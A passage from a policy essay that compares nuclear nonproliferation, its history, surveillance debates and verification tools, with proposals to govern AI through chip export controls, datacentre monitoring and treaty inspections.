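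Fourteen countries got centrifuges, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp as saying this took "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Several of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most states are satisfied with having the option to build one and value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than an arsenal. He would keep export controls, which still limit the spread of better centrifuges, but he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

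American officials had some warning of this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a declassified report by Union Carbide, a contractor for the American nuclear program. The report concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

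That qualification matters because Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used foreign designs or parts for their centrifuges. States in a hurry sought foreign help even if they could have managed without it. A list of countries that got centrifuges can also make building them look easier than it is if governments that tried and failed left fewer records.

### Why later projects took longer

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans looked at 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, meaning those where a country's top leaders had clearly committed to getting a bomb. He found that projects became slower and less successful over time, whereas the reverse would be expected if technology had been the main obstacle.

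| Start of project | Projects | Produced a bomb | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The outcome of Iran's project was uncertain when Hymans wrote, and it still has no known bomb. If Iran counts as a failure, there were seven failures, all among the ten later projects. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of all seven earlier projects succeeding would be:

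*(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) = about 0.6%*

So the slowdown is probably real, even with so few cases. The harder question is what caused it.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for why nuclear weapons projects failed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and failed, and on average the states that succeeded were poorer when they started than the ones that did not. Hymans blames management, because the first nuclear powers let scientists and engineers make technical decisions, while most of the later projects were in countries where a dominant leader could overrule experts, reward flatterers and set impossible deadlines. Such leaders interfere more when they want a bomb more badly.

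China is an apparent exception, because it tested a bomb after nine years under Mao Zedong. Hymans credits the project's manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his scientists from politics and finished three years early. A merely competent manager might not have finished before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, two years after the test. It sent many experts to work on farms and wrecked China's nuclear submarine project.

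Foreign help does not easily make up for bad management. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a laboratory on an island to develop controlled fusion. Perón announced that Richter had succeeded, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's own physicists. Hymans thinks a badly run government looking for foreign weapons experts will often be unable to tell them from cranks and spies.

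Scientists can also refuse or leave. Yugoslavia's ruler, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Many of them had trained in Western laboratories. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers, including important members of the nuclear program, moved abroad for better careers, and some of those who stayed worked against the bomb.

Hymans gives the NPT little of the credit because the slowdown was already clear in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were weak enough for Iraq to hide a huge program. This is a good argument against inspections as the main cause, but it works less well against pressure from other governments. The United States was blocking sales of sensitive plants and threatening its allies in the same decade the slowdown began. Hymans also counts every project a government shut down as a failure, so his totals can't separate projects that went badly from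 projects that ended because of outside pressure. North Korea is also a problem for his argument, because it got a bomb even though few countries have a more dominant leader.

### Where the answers fit together

Hymans and Kemp seem to contradict each other partly because they address different questions. Kemp mostly asks whether a country can build centrifuges, while Hymans asks whether it can finish a whole weapons project. Kemp agrees that running a research program is still hard. He thinks this difficulty held back Libya and possibly Iraq but will stop only a small group of future states, whereas Hymans expects it to trouble most developing countries. Neither thinks many governments want a bomb.

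Technical difficulty alone only delays a determined state. Successful projects after 1970 took about ten years longer on average than earlier ones, and other governments could use that time to discover them and press for a halt. Delay also left time for the state's own government to change, as happened in Argentina and Brazil.

Inspections can make technical delays more useful by giving other governments evidence they can act on. Iran needed almost 20 years to get from its first centrifuge designs to enriching uranium at Natanz. In 2003 inspectors began publishing details of its undeclared work, which other governments later used to justify sanctions. Slow technical progress, inspections and pressure all contributed to the 2015 nuclear deal. The inspectors' evidence increased support for sanctions, without which Iran would have had little reason to stop.

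The United States found out about the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programs years before either country had a bomb, so it had time to act. It failed to stop them mainly because it was unwilling to press its partners hard enough. Neither country had joined the NPT, so Washington also could not accuse them of breaking it.

Most countries never reached this stage because they didn't want a bomb enough to try. Betts and Kemp are probably closest to the truth about these countries, though the treaty also made it easier for them to go without a bomb by reassuring them about their neighbors. The other explanations matter most for the roughly 20 states that SWP says have considered nuclear weapons since 1970. US pressure has the best-documented successes in this group, and mismanagement and technical difficulty gave it more time to work.

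The answers still conflict over what governments should do next. Kemp would shift effort from controlling technology to dealing with threats and status. Hymans thinks governments have exaggerated the danger and warns against both tighter secrecy in science and preventive attacks. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that cooperation between rival great powers should be the priority. A government that assumes bomb programs are hard to organize might wait when it ought to act. If it assumes they are easy, it might start a war over a program that was going nowhere, much as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a program that had already ended.

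### The treaty after the 2026 conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, with no agreed document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before.

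The conference decides by consensus, so any one of about 130 delegations could have blocked the text. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a short draft early and kept removing whatever delegations objected to. By the fourth version he had taken out the mention of North Korea's weapons and the call for a new treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. But the United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear program, Iran refused to let the document single it out, and he could not settle the dispute. He withdrew the draft so that neither country would have to block it publicly.

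The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the last version and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference to distort the facts about a country they had attacked. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Do calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

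SWP thinks this is too gloomy, and the record supports that view. Conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty survived. Its legal obligations don't depend on a final document. Most delegations in 2026 would have accepted even a very weak text, and when the conference produced none, they defended the treaty in their closing speeches. If the NPT's value comes from reassuring neighbors and guiding enforcement, a failed conference does little direct damage to either.

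The attacks on Iran are a more serious problem. SWP notes that critics at the conference objected to strikes on declared plants under IAEA safeguards, where inspectors had found no sign of diverted material. A government that opens its plants to inspectors expects to gain some security in return, and it gains less if another country may bomb the plants anyway.

It is unclear how far other governments will draw this lesson. Iran was an unusual member, since it had enriched uranium to 60 percent and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its obligations. Brazil or Japan could reasonably conclude that their own inspected plants are in no danger. States with powerful enemies and something to hide have more reason to worry, and those are the states inspectors most need to inspect.

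The attacks have already damaged the flow of information from inspectors, which is the part of the system with the best evidence behind it. In September 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the agency's lack of information about Iran a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Governments can still press Iran, but they now know much less about the activities they want it to stop.

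SWP sees two trends that could eventually destroy the treaty. Russia and China may increasingly use their nuclear weapons to shield wars of expansion, and the United States may become less willing to protect its allies and enforce the rules. Both trends would make more states want a bomb while reducing the pressure on them not to build one. SWP found no evidence that any American ally has so far decided to build a bomb.

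An Iranian withdrawal from the treaty, or an Iranian bomb, would be a much harder test than a failed conference. Hymans points out that earlier shocks, including India's test in 1974, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's first tests, did not set off the wave of imitators many people feared. But most of the countries that might have followed could count on American protection, and several are now openly asking whether they still can.

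## Judging how much watching of people this took

None of the main explanations for the slow spread of nuclear weapons relies on governments watching ordinary people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that the bombs turned out to be hard to make, and in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he asks what would have happened if they had been easy.

### If anyone could build a bomb

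In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard also realizes that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Secrecy would not last long. Szilard could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Scientists abroad would find the method independently. Controls on materials would fail too, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

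Deterrence and moral norms work on most people, but here a few exceptions would be enough to ruin hundreds of cities. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for these exceptions, people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

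Stronger norms might shrink this group, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers and the number needed is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the group prevents disaster only if the number needed is above 5,000. The chance of that is:

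*log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 = about 7.5%*

That leaves preventive policing, which means stopping each attacker before the attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the recordings and alerts officers if someone seems to be preparing something terrible. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of global output.

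Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless governments get far better at stopping individuals, at resolving disputes among themselves, or both. (By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's people dead, or global output cut by more than half for over a decade.) He calls the truth of this "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.

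Real nuclear weapons are consistent with his view. He calls restricting access to materials "a great way" to reduce some dangers. He also thinks bombs that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not threaten civilization, and real ones are much harder to build.

### What governments watched

Nuclear controls involved a good deal of surveillance, some of it very intrusive, but little of it covered whole populations.

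| What governments or inspectors watched | Example | Whom this affected |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Measuring plutonium at Rokkasho | Almost nobody outside the plant |
| Facilities | Satellite images of Natanz | People at the site, incidentally |
| Trade | Export licenses for inverters | Exporters and their customers |
| Officials and specialists | Background checks on American plutonium workers | The workers and people they knew |
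| Whole populations | Radiation detectors at American ports | Anyone whose vehicle or cargo passed through |

The port detectors come closest to mass surveillance, but they measure radiation and don't record what people say or do. A more troubling program followed the attacks of September 2001. Federal teams looking for a bomb chose sites by religion and secretly measured radiation, without warrants, at more than 100 Muslim homes, businesses and mosques around Washington.

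Intelligence agencies aimed most of their nuclear spying at foreign governments, companies and suspects such as A. Q. Khan. Governments also watched their own scientists closely. Relyea (1981) traces American atomic secrecy to the Second World War, when the government developed the bomb. Army agents followed J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, opened his mail and listened to his phone calls. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took away his security clearance after a hearing about his communist friends and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

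All this watching missed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb and confessed only in 1950. Catching him might not have delayed the Soviet bomb by much. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb within another year or two without its spies.

The Atomic Energy Act also restricts what people in the United States may say about nuclear weapons. It treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after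 a newspaper printed similar information. The law applies to everyone, but officials enforced it by reacting to publications, without monitoring everyone's conversations.

The Soviet Union is the large exception to this pattern. It housed its weapons workers in closed cities and relied more on secret police and sealed borders than on accurate accounting to protect its plutonium. The thefts of the early 1990s came after that system broke down. Soviet leaders would have watched their population even if they had never built the bomb, but the surveillance helped secure an enormous stock of fissile material. The claim that nonproliferation needed no mass surveillance is therefore much stronger for democracies than for the world as a whole.

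### Fears of a plutonium economy

In the 1970s many people expected that democracies would also need far more surveillance. American and British nuclear officials wanted to separate plutonium from used fuel and burn it in power stations, including "breeder" reactors that make more plutonium than they use. Tonnes of weapon-usable material would then move between plants as ordinary commercial fuel. In December 1974 Environmental Action ran the headline "Plutonium recycle or civil liberties? We can't have both".

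Ayres (1975) made the fullest argument in *Policing Plutonium*, an article in a Harvard law journal. Ayres accepted that two decades of safeguards in the private nuclear industry had posed no serious threat to civil liberties. But the AEC allowed a 0.5 percent error in accounting for plutonium, so a careful employee might gradually take enough for a bomb before the accounts showed a loss. Companies would have to watch their workers to make up for the imprecise accounts.

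In 1974 Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission order investigations of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to plutonium. At Kerr-McGee's nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests. Examiners asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had had an affair with a colleague. The company demoted those who refused and gave them menial jobs.

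Ayres expected surveillance to spread to outsiders. A report to the AEC had recommended preparing for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders, and infiltrating groups that might attempt one. Wiretaps would be easy to get, since judges had refused only 5 of 1,676 applications in 1971 and 1972. If thieves stole plutonium, police would have trouble detecting it from a distance, so they might search whole neighborhoods house by house, perhaps under martial law. Ayres thought no court would stop them while a city was in danger. He therefore wanted the country to weigh the loss of liberty before allowing plutonium into circulation.

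Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, led by a physicist who supported nuclear power, reached similar conclusions. Its report, *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (Flowers, 1976), warned that a security force for a plutonium economy would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and "monitor the activities of nuclear employees and members of the public". The force would also need powers to search and to clear whole areas. The commission stressed that it was worried about the next fifty years, not the next ten.

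In May 1977, according to Hansard (1977), the record of parliamentary debates, the British government replied that it would consider security when planning nuclear systems, partly to limit any measures that might threaten civil liberties. In a debate that December, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1977), a Welsh member of Parliament cited the commission's estimate of several thousand plutonium shipments by 2030 and argued that officials would end up watching workers' families and friends as well. The Department of Energy had said it would not watch opponents of nuclear power unless their activities were "subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful". The member pointed out that English law had no crime of subversion, so ministers could stretch the word to cover views they disliked.

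The journalist Robert Jungk took the argument furthest. In *The Nuclear State* (1977), he saw "no fundamental difference between atoms for peace and atoms for war". The Robert Jungk Bibliothek, a library in Salzburg, quotes his prediction that once there were enough nuclear sites, strict surveillance and control would "leave their mark permanently on the political climate".

### Why it did not happen

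The United States turned away from reprocessing before the predictions could come true. President Ford called for a delay in October 1976, and President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977. Both mainly worried that other countries would get the bomb, particularly after India's test. An American assessment excerpted in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, concluded that the risks of recycling "weigh strongly against" introducing it. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company built a commercial plant, because fresh uranium was cheaper.

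Nuclear power was also growing more slowly than people had expected. In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, Stanford law professor Barton (1981) blamed high interest rates, regulatory delays and weaker demand for energy. He thought plutonium recycling would not be the main civil liberties problem for at least a decade, and he worried more about terrorists with material from a military program or a foreign source.

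By then the government had plans for such an emergency. If someone claimed to have hidden a bomb, the FBI would take charge and specialist teams from the Department of Energy would search for it. Barton thought this might also lead to intensive surveillance, detention and interrogation. But these powers were meant for a crisis and did not require constant monitoring of the public. Everyday restrictions applied mostly to nuclear sites, where American rules called for barriers, alarms, surveillance and, if necessary, deadly force (Diamond, 1981).

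The commission's fifty years end in 2026. Britain separated plutonium for decades but gave up on breeder reactors in the 1990s, so most of the shipments never took place. France is a better test of the warnings because it regularly recycles plutonium in ordinary power reactors. Trucks carry the plutonium across the country under armed escort, and the government vets workers and keeps routes secret. France has not put its population under general surveillance to protect plutonium, which suggests Jungk was too pessimistic about a program of that size. The French case is weaker evidence against the British commission, which had a much larger plutonium economy in mind.

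Ayres was right that the amount of watching depends on how much weapon-usable material is in circulation and how many people handle it. The United States avoided having to vet and guard a much larger industry because it left plutonium in used fuel, a decision it made mostly for other reasons.

### Replies to Bostrom

The plutonium debate suggests keeping the dangerous ingredient scarce, an option that Bostrom's thought experiment rules out. His critics disagree about how often that will be possible. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance. Other critics reply that very few people want to kill on such a scale and that those who do are often incompetent. Aum Shinrikyo only partly supports this, since it failed to get a nuclear bomb but made sarin.

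Critics also object that the remedy may make people avoid unusual ideas because they know they are being watched, and that a government could start using it against protesters. If everyone relied on one system, a hidden flaw in it could be disastrous. Bostrom acknowledges several of these drawbacks, but thinks they might be worth accepting if the alternative were losing whole cities.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than Hanson does. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy isn't what makes bombs expensive. The obstacle is fissile material, which nobody could have known before physicists understood fission. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would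 have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to start one, which might then burn across the planet. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a safe past is weak evidence that no easy method of destruction exists.

Even so, Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are "other ways out". He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom as they have now. "Provably" here means with very strong legal and technical guarantees, since nobody could prove this mathematically. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement. But he has not designed such a system, and a government that controlled one might remove its safeguards.

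Bostrom's defenders can reasonably argue that the nuclear record doesn't refute him, because it shows only that governments can control a weapon without mass surveillance when the weapon is hard to make. It provides little evidence about a weapon that anyone could build from common materials, or about something people can copy freely, such as an open-weight AI model. The record does refute the broader claim that every technology capable of destroying cities requires watching everyone, but Bostrom doesn't make that claim.

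Between these extremes, governments may be able to create a scarce ingredient where none exists. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Officials would have to watch the companies and check their customers, much as they check buyers of nuclear equipment.

Ayres and Bostrom both thought governments should act before the danger arrived. Ayres wanted them to consider rejecting a technology if policing it would restrict freedom too much, whereas Bostrom suggests that they might build the capacity for surveillance early and keep most of it switched off, because they could have only days to respond to a new danger. Ayres's approach is safer for civil liberties, but it works only if people can foresee the danger, as they could with plutonium.

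## Comparing AI chips and datacentres with fissile material and nuclear plants

Specialized chips are the best candidate for a scarce ingredient in AI. Companies train their most capable models by running tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips together for months, and need more of them to run the models afterwards. Policy writers call the processing power these chips provide "compute".

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that governments can track chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. They also cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests.

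That correlation shows that compute matters, but it also shows where the comparison is weakest. A state with a tenth of the uranium it needs cannot build a bomb, while a company with a tenth of the compute can still train a somewhat weaker model. Limiting chips can slow a project, but there is no clear amount of compute below which it is harmless.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Fissile material | AI chips |
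|---|---|---|
| Producers | Significant enrichment plants in 14 states, reprocessing plants in ten | One company makes most advanced processors; three make the memory |
| Amount in existence | Over 1,200 tons of highly enriched uranium in 2016, plus plutonium | About 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025 |
| Lawful uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Nearly everything people do with them |
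| Signature | Radioactive, with isotopes that reveal its history | None from a single chip; a lot of heat from a large site |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No, a chip works for several years |
| Amount needed | IAEA planning figures unchanged for decades | Grows about fivefold a year for leading models; falls for any fixed level of ability |

The small number of producers is the best reason to think that chips could be easier to control than uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC has most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors and nearly all the capacity for the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI.

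Packaging and memory are better places to apply controls than processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processors. Most of the other advanced processors went into phones, computers and other products that nobody is trying to restrict.

China shows how much these bottlenecks matter. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, relied on TSMC processors and imported memory until the United States tightened export rules. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the American market leader. By contrast, Kemp thinks most states could build a basic centrifuge without help.

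Chips are harder to control than fissile material, mainly because so many are in ordinary use. Epoch AI puts the number at 20 million, counting only specialized AI chips from the five largest designers. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But five large technology companies own about 71 percent of the compute, Epoch AI estimates.

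Nobody counts AI chips as carefully as the IAEA counts uranium. In May 2025, inspectors knew Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production that year range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests that the low figure may include only chips made entirely in China.

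A new tracking system would miss the chips already sold, but this matters less than it seems. The compute that companies buy each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, we can work out how much of all the compute ever sold will come from the next two years:

*1 − 1 ÷ 2.5² = 84%*

So a system that began with new chips could cover most of the world's compute within two years, even if every old chip stayed in service. Uranium inspectors have to account for old stocks as well as new production, because material from the 1960s can still be used in a bomb.

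A more serious difficulty is that any given ability needs less compute over time. Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A treaty that applied above some amount of compute would therefore need to keep adjusting its threshold, as Baker notes. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds every year, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms would fall to about 300 grams after three years, and its accounting methods would no longer work.

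### Smuggling, renting and lawful sales

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still moved some there. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. You et al. put the price of the H100, one of the models involved, at over $20,000, so the case probably involved fewer than 8,000 chips.

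The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is 0.7 percent of the 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025. The same share of the world's highly enriched uranium would be enough for roughly 300 bombs. Chip controls can work despite far more leakage than nuclear controls can, at least when the aim is to keep a rival country behind. They may not stop a small group that needs only a few thousand chips.

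A developer can also rent chips in another country without moving them across a border, whereas uranium has to be at the plant that enriches it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many customers connect remotely.

Lawful sales can matter more than smuggling. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one of the models the smugglers had been moving, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Export controls last only as long as the exporting governments want them, which was also a problem for the Nuclear Suppliers Group when its members made an exception for India.

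### Measuring a site in Texas

Individual chips are hard to follow after they are sold, but the largest data centers are easy to see. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them. The biggest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computers can draw 1,246 megawatts, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor generates.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find and measure these sites. They start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and look for large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. The generators are usually diesel, so in the United States they normally need an air quality permit. Local governments often publish the permit applications, which give the number of generators and sometimes include the building plans.

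Stargate, a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, shows how the analysts combine this evidence. Free, low-resolution satellite images told them roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images showed rows of rectangular units beside the buildings, each with 24 fans, which they recognized as air-cooled chillers. They then estimated how much heat each unit could remove and used this formula:

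*power for computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. A report from Crusoe, the site's developer, gave separate figures for the site's power and number of chips. The analysts had six estimates of the power each building needed, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Dividing that by 1.4, their usual allowance for cooling and other losses at sites like this, leaves about 105 megawatts per building for computers.

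Epoch AI now puts the whole site at 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about eight such buildings. It estimates that its chips have the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

The cooling method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 calculated from a permit. But the estimate can be badly wrong if analysts mistake the type of cooling, as they once did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. They got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

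Satellite images can also show datacentre activity in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the history of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, building by building, from October 2023 onward. Analysts took blurred fan blades, water vapor over the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that a building was running. In August 2026 they estimated that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about a twelfth of Abilene's.

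Even so, outsiders can account for only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of it on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps an earlier version of the database with 86 sites, notes that only three were in China and attributes this to the limits of public sources. Governments have better satellites and can intercept messages, so they probably know about more sites.

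### Easy to see, hard to understand

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so a gigawatt data center must release about a gigawatt of heat. In this respect, a large data center is more like a nuclear reactor than a centrifuge plant, which is much easier to hide. A large data center also needs a big connection to the power grid and usually attracts the local press.

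Building a large datacentre gives less warning than building most nuclear plants. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

The bigger problem is knowing what a site is for. If inspectors find an enrichment plant that a state hasn't declared, the state has already broken its agreement. A newly discovered data center is normally legal, and its cooling towers look the same whether its chips are answering schoolchildren's questions or training a model that can attack power grids. The owner can switch between the two without changing the site's exterior. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using the chips, because rental deals are secret.

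Baker finds no obvious AI equivalent of the particle samples that inspectors take at enrichment plants. An inspector would need access to the chips, the code or the model, all of which contain secrets.

Smaller sites are also harder to detect from outside. Epoch AI warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts are too obscure for its methods to find reliably, and that together they could hold a lot of compute. Even some larger buildings are hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

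A rough calculation shows how quickly this could matter. At Colossus 2, each H100's worth of compute takes about 0.84 kilowatts, so a project that needs 100,000 H100s would draw 84 megawatts. Suppose the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds every year. After four years the project would need:

*100,000 ÷ 3⁴ = about 1,200 H100s, drawing about 1 megawatt*

Many ordinary factories use that much power, so nobody could find such a project by looking for heat. A government would have to rely on sales records, cloud companies and informants.

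Meanwhile, the leading companies keep building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites are therefore good at finding the first projects to reach a new level of ability, but may miss others that reach it a few years later.

### Which inspection tools carry over

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about verifying a treaty on AI. The proposed treaty would cover only training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips. States would declare where those chips are, inspectors would check the declarations much as they check uranium accounts, and the chips would keep hard-to-falsify records of their activity.

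Baker compares the likely objections with those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies would worry about revealing where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. Companies would also worry about spies among the inspectors, but states that had the same fear about their centrifuge designs still accepted cameras and inspectors nearby. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, if the treaty left out consumer chips.

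This case depends on technology that did not exist when Baker wrote. Inspectors would need a secure and affordable way to learn what a chip had been doing without seeing the company's data. Without one, they could confirm that 100,000 chips were in the right building, but not that the company was using them lawfully.

Baker also recommends starting with a weak system that governments can strengthen. The IAEA first inspected only research and experimental reactors and widened its checks in stages. Changes it could make by majority vote came years faster than those each country had to ratify, so a treaty that gives inspectors flexible powers from the start should adapt more easily. This would be especially useful for AI because the technology changes quickly.

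In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. Krawec considers how technically complex each tool would be to adapt for AI, who would have to cooperate, whether anyone would want to adapt it, and how soon that could happen, and discusses three of the tools in detail.

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
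|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers and other public sources | Public database of AI models, companies and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as incidents and test results | Medium |
| Itemized list of a plant's nuclear material | Confidential list of a data center's chips and other hardware | Low |

The IAEA refreshes its database twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Krawec rates a similar database for AI highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. A hardware list scores low because no international body has the authority to demand one.

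These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how well it would detect cheating. The system for nuclear material is based on itemized lists, and public sources only help inspectors decide what to check. The AI tools that are ready now are therefore mostly supporting tools.

### Tracking every chip

Hendrycks and colleagues would first require anyone selling advanced AI chips to have a license identifying the chips and the buyer, and require owners to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. The disposal of old chips would also be verified. The system would track hardware and businesses, with little need to watch anyone else.

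Unlike uranium, a chip can also report its location, which it can estimate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known places. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could shut down if they left an approved country, and could need regular permission to keep working. They think manufacturers could add much of this to existing chips through software updates.

One objection to remote off switches is that they would give the government controlling them enormous power over other countries that use the chips. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its chips. Nvidia denied having any and argued that off switches would help hackers. Buyers who fear such a switch have a good reason to support a Chinese supplier, much as nuclear export controls encouraged some states to make their own equipment.

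Smugglers also have no reason to install an update that reports them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would not be perfectly secure and present them as an addition to export controls. But they also claim that satellites can "easily" detect undeclared data centers. That is plausible for a gigawatt site, but the gaps in Epoch AI's coverage suggest that it is wrong for small ones. Their chip controls mainly target terrorists and small hostile states, which are more likely to have small sites.

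### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

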